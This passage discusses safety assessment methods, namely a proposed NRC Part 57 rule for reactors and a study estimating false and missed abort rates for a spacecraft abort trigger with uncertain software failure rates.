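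The proposed Part 57 partly avoids the problem by basing its assessment on a severe accident rather than on the probability of one. It would also limit each reactor to 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, which would exclude larger designs without requiring a separate analysis of more extreme accidents. Dickson and colleagues say the NRC has asked whether to replace this limit with one based on performance. These rules are easier to check than a long list of probabilities, but someone still has to decide which accidents are credible.

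Software flaws are harder to include. Analysts can estimate how likely a flight is to produce the readings that would trigger a known flaw, but they have little evidence about undiscovered flaws and may have to assume a failure rate for them.

Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, show how much can depend on this estimate. They analysed a low-pressure trigger with four sensors and three flight computers, using both published and fictitious failure rates. Their upper estimates were one false abort in about 1.8 million flights and one missed abort in about 2.7 million cases where the crew needed to leave. Nearly all the risk came from shared failures, and about three-quarters of the false aborts came from computer hardware failing together.

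They then added software to reject bad sensor readings. It reduced false aborts by about 11%, after allowing for the new failures it could cause. But they had no failure rate for this software, so they reused their rate for the flight computers' software. If the real rate were more than about 4.4 times as high, the new software would cause more false aborts than it prevented.

Melcher and colleagues thought their assumed rate was probably too high, in which case the software would help more than they calculated. Their method can also test a design when the exact rate is unknown. If the design meets its target with pessimistic failure rates, engineers may not need a better estimate. If it meets the target only when the software is almost perfect, they should look for a simpler design or a backup that does not use the same software.
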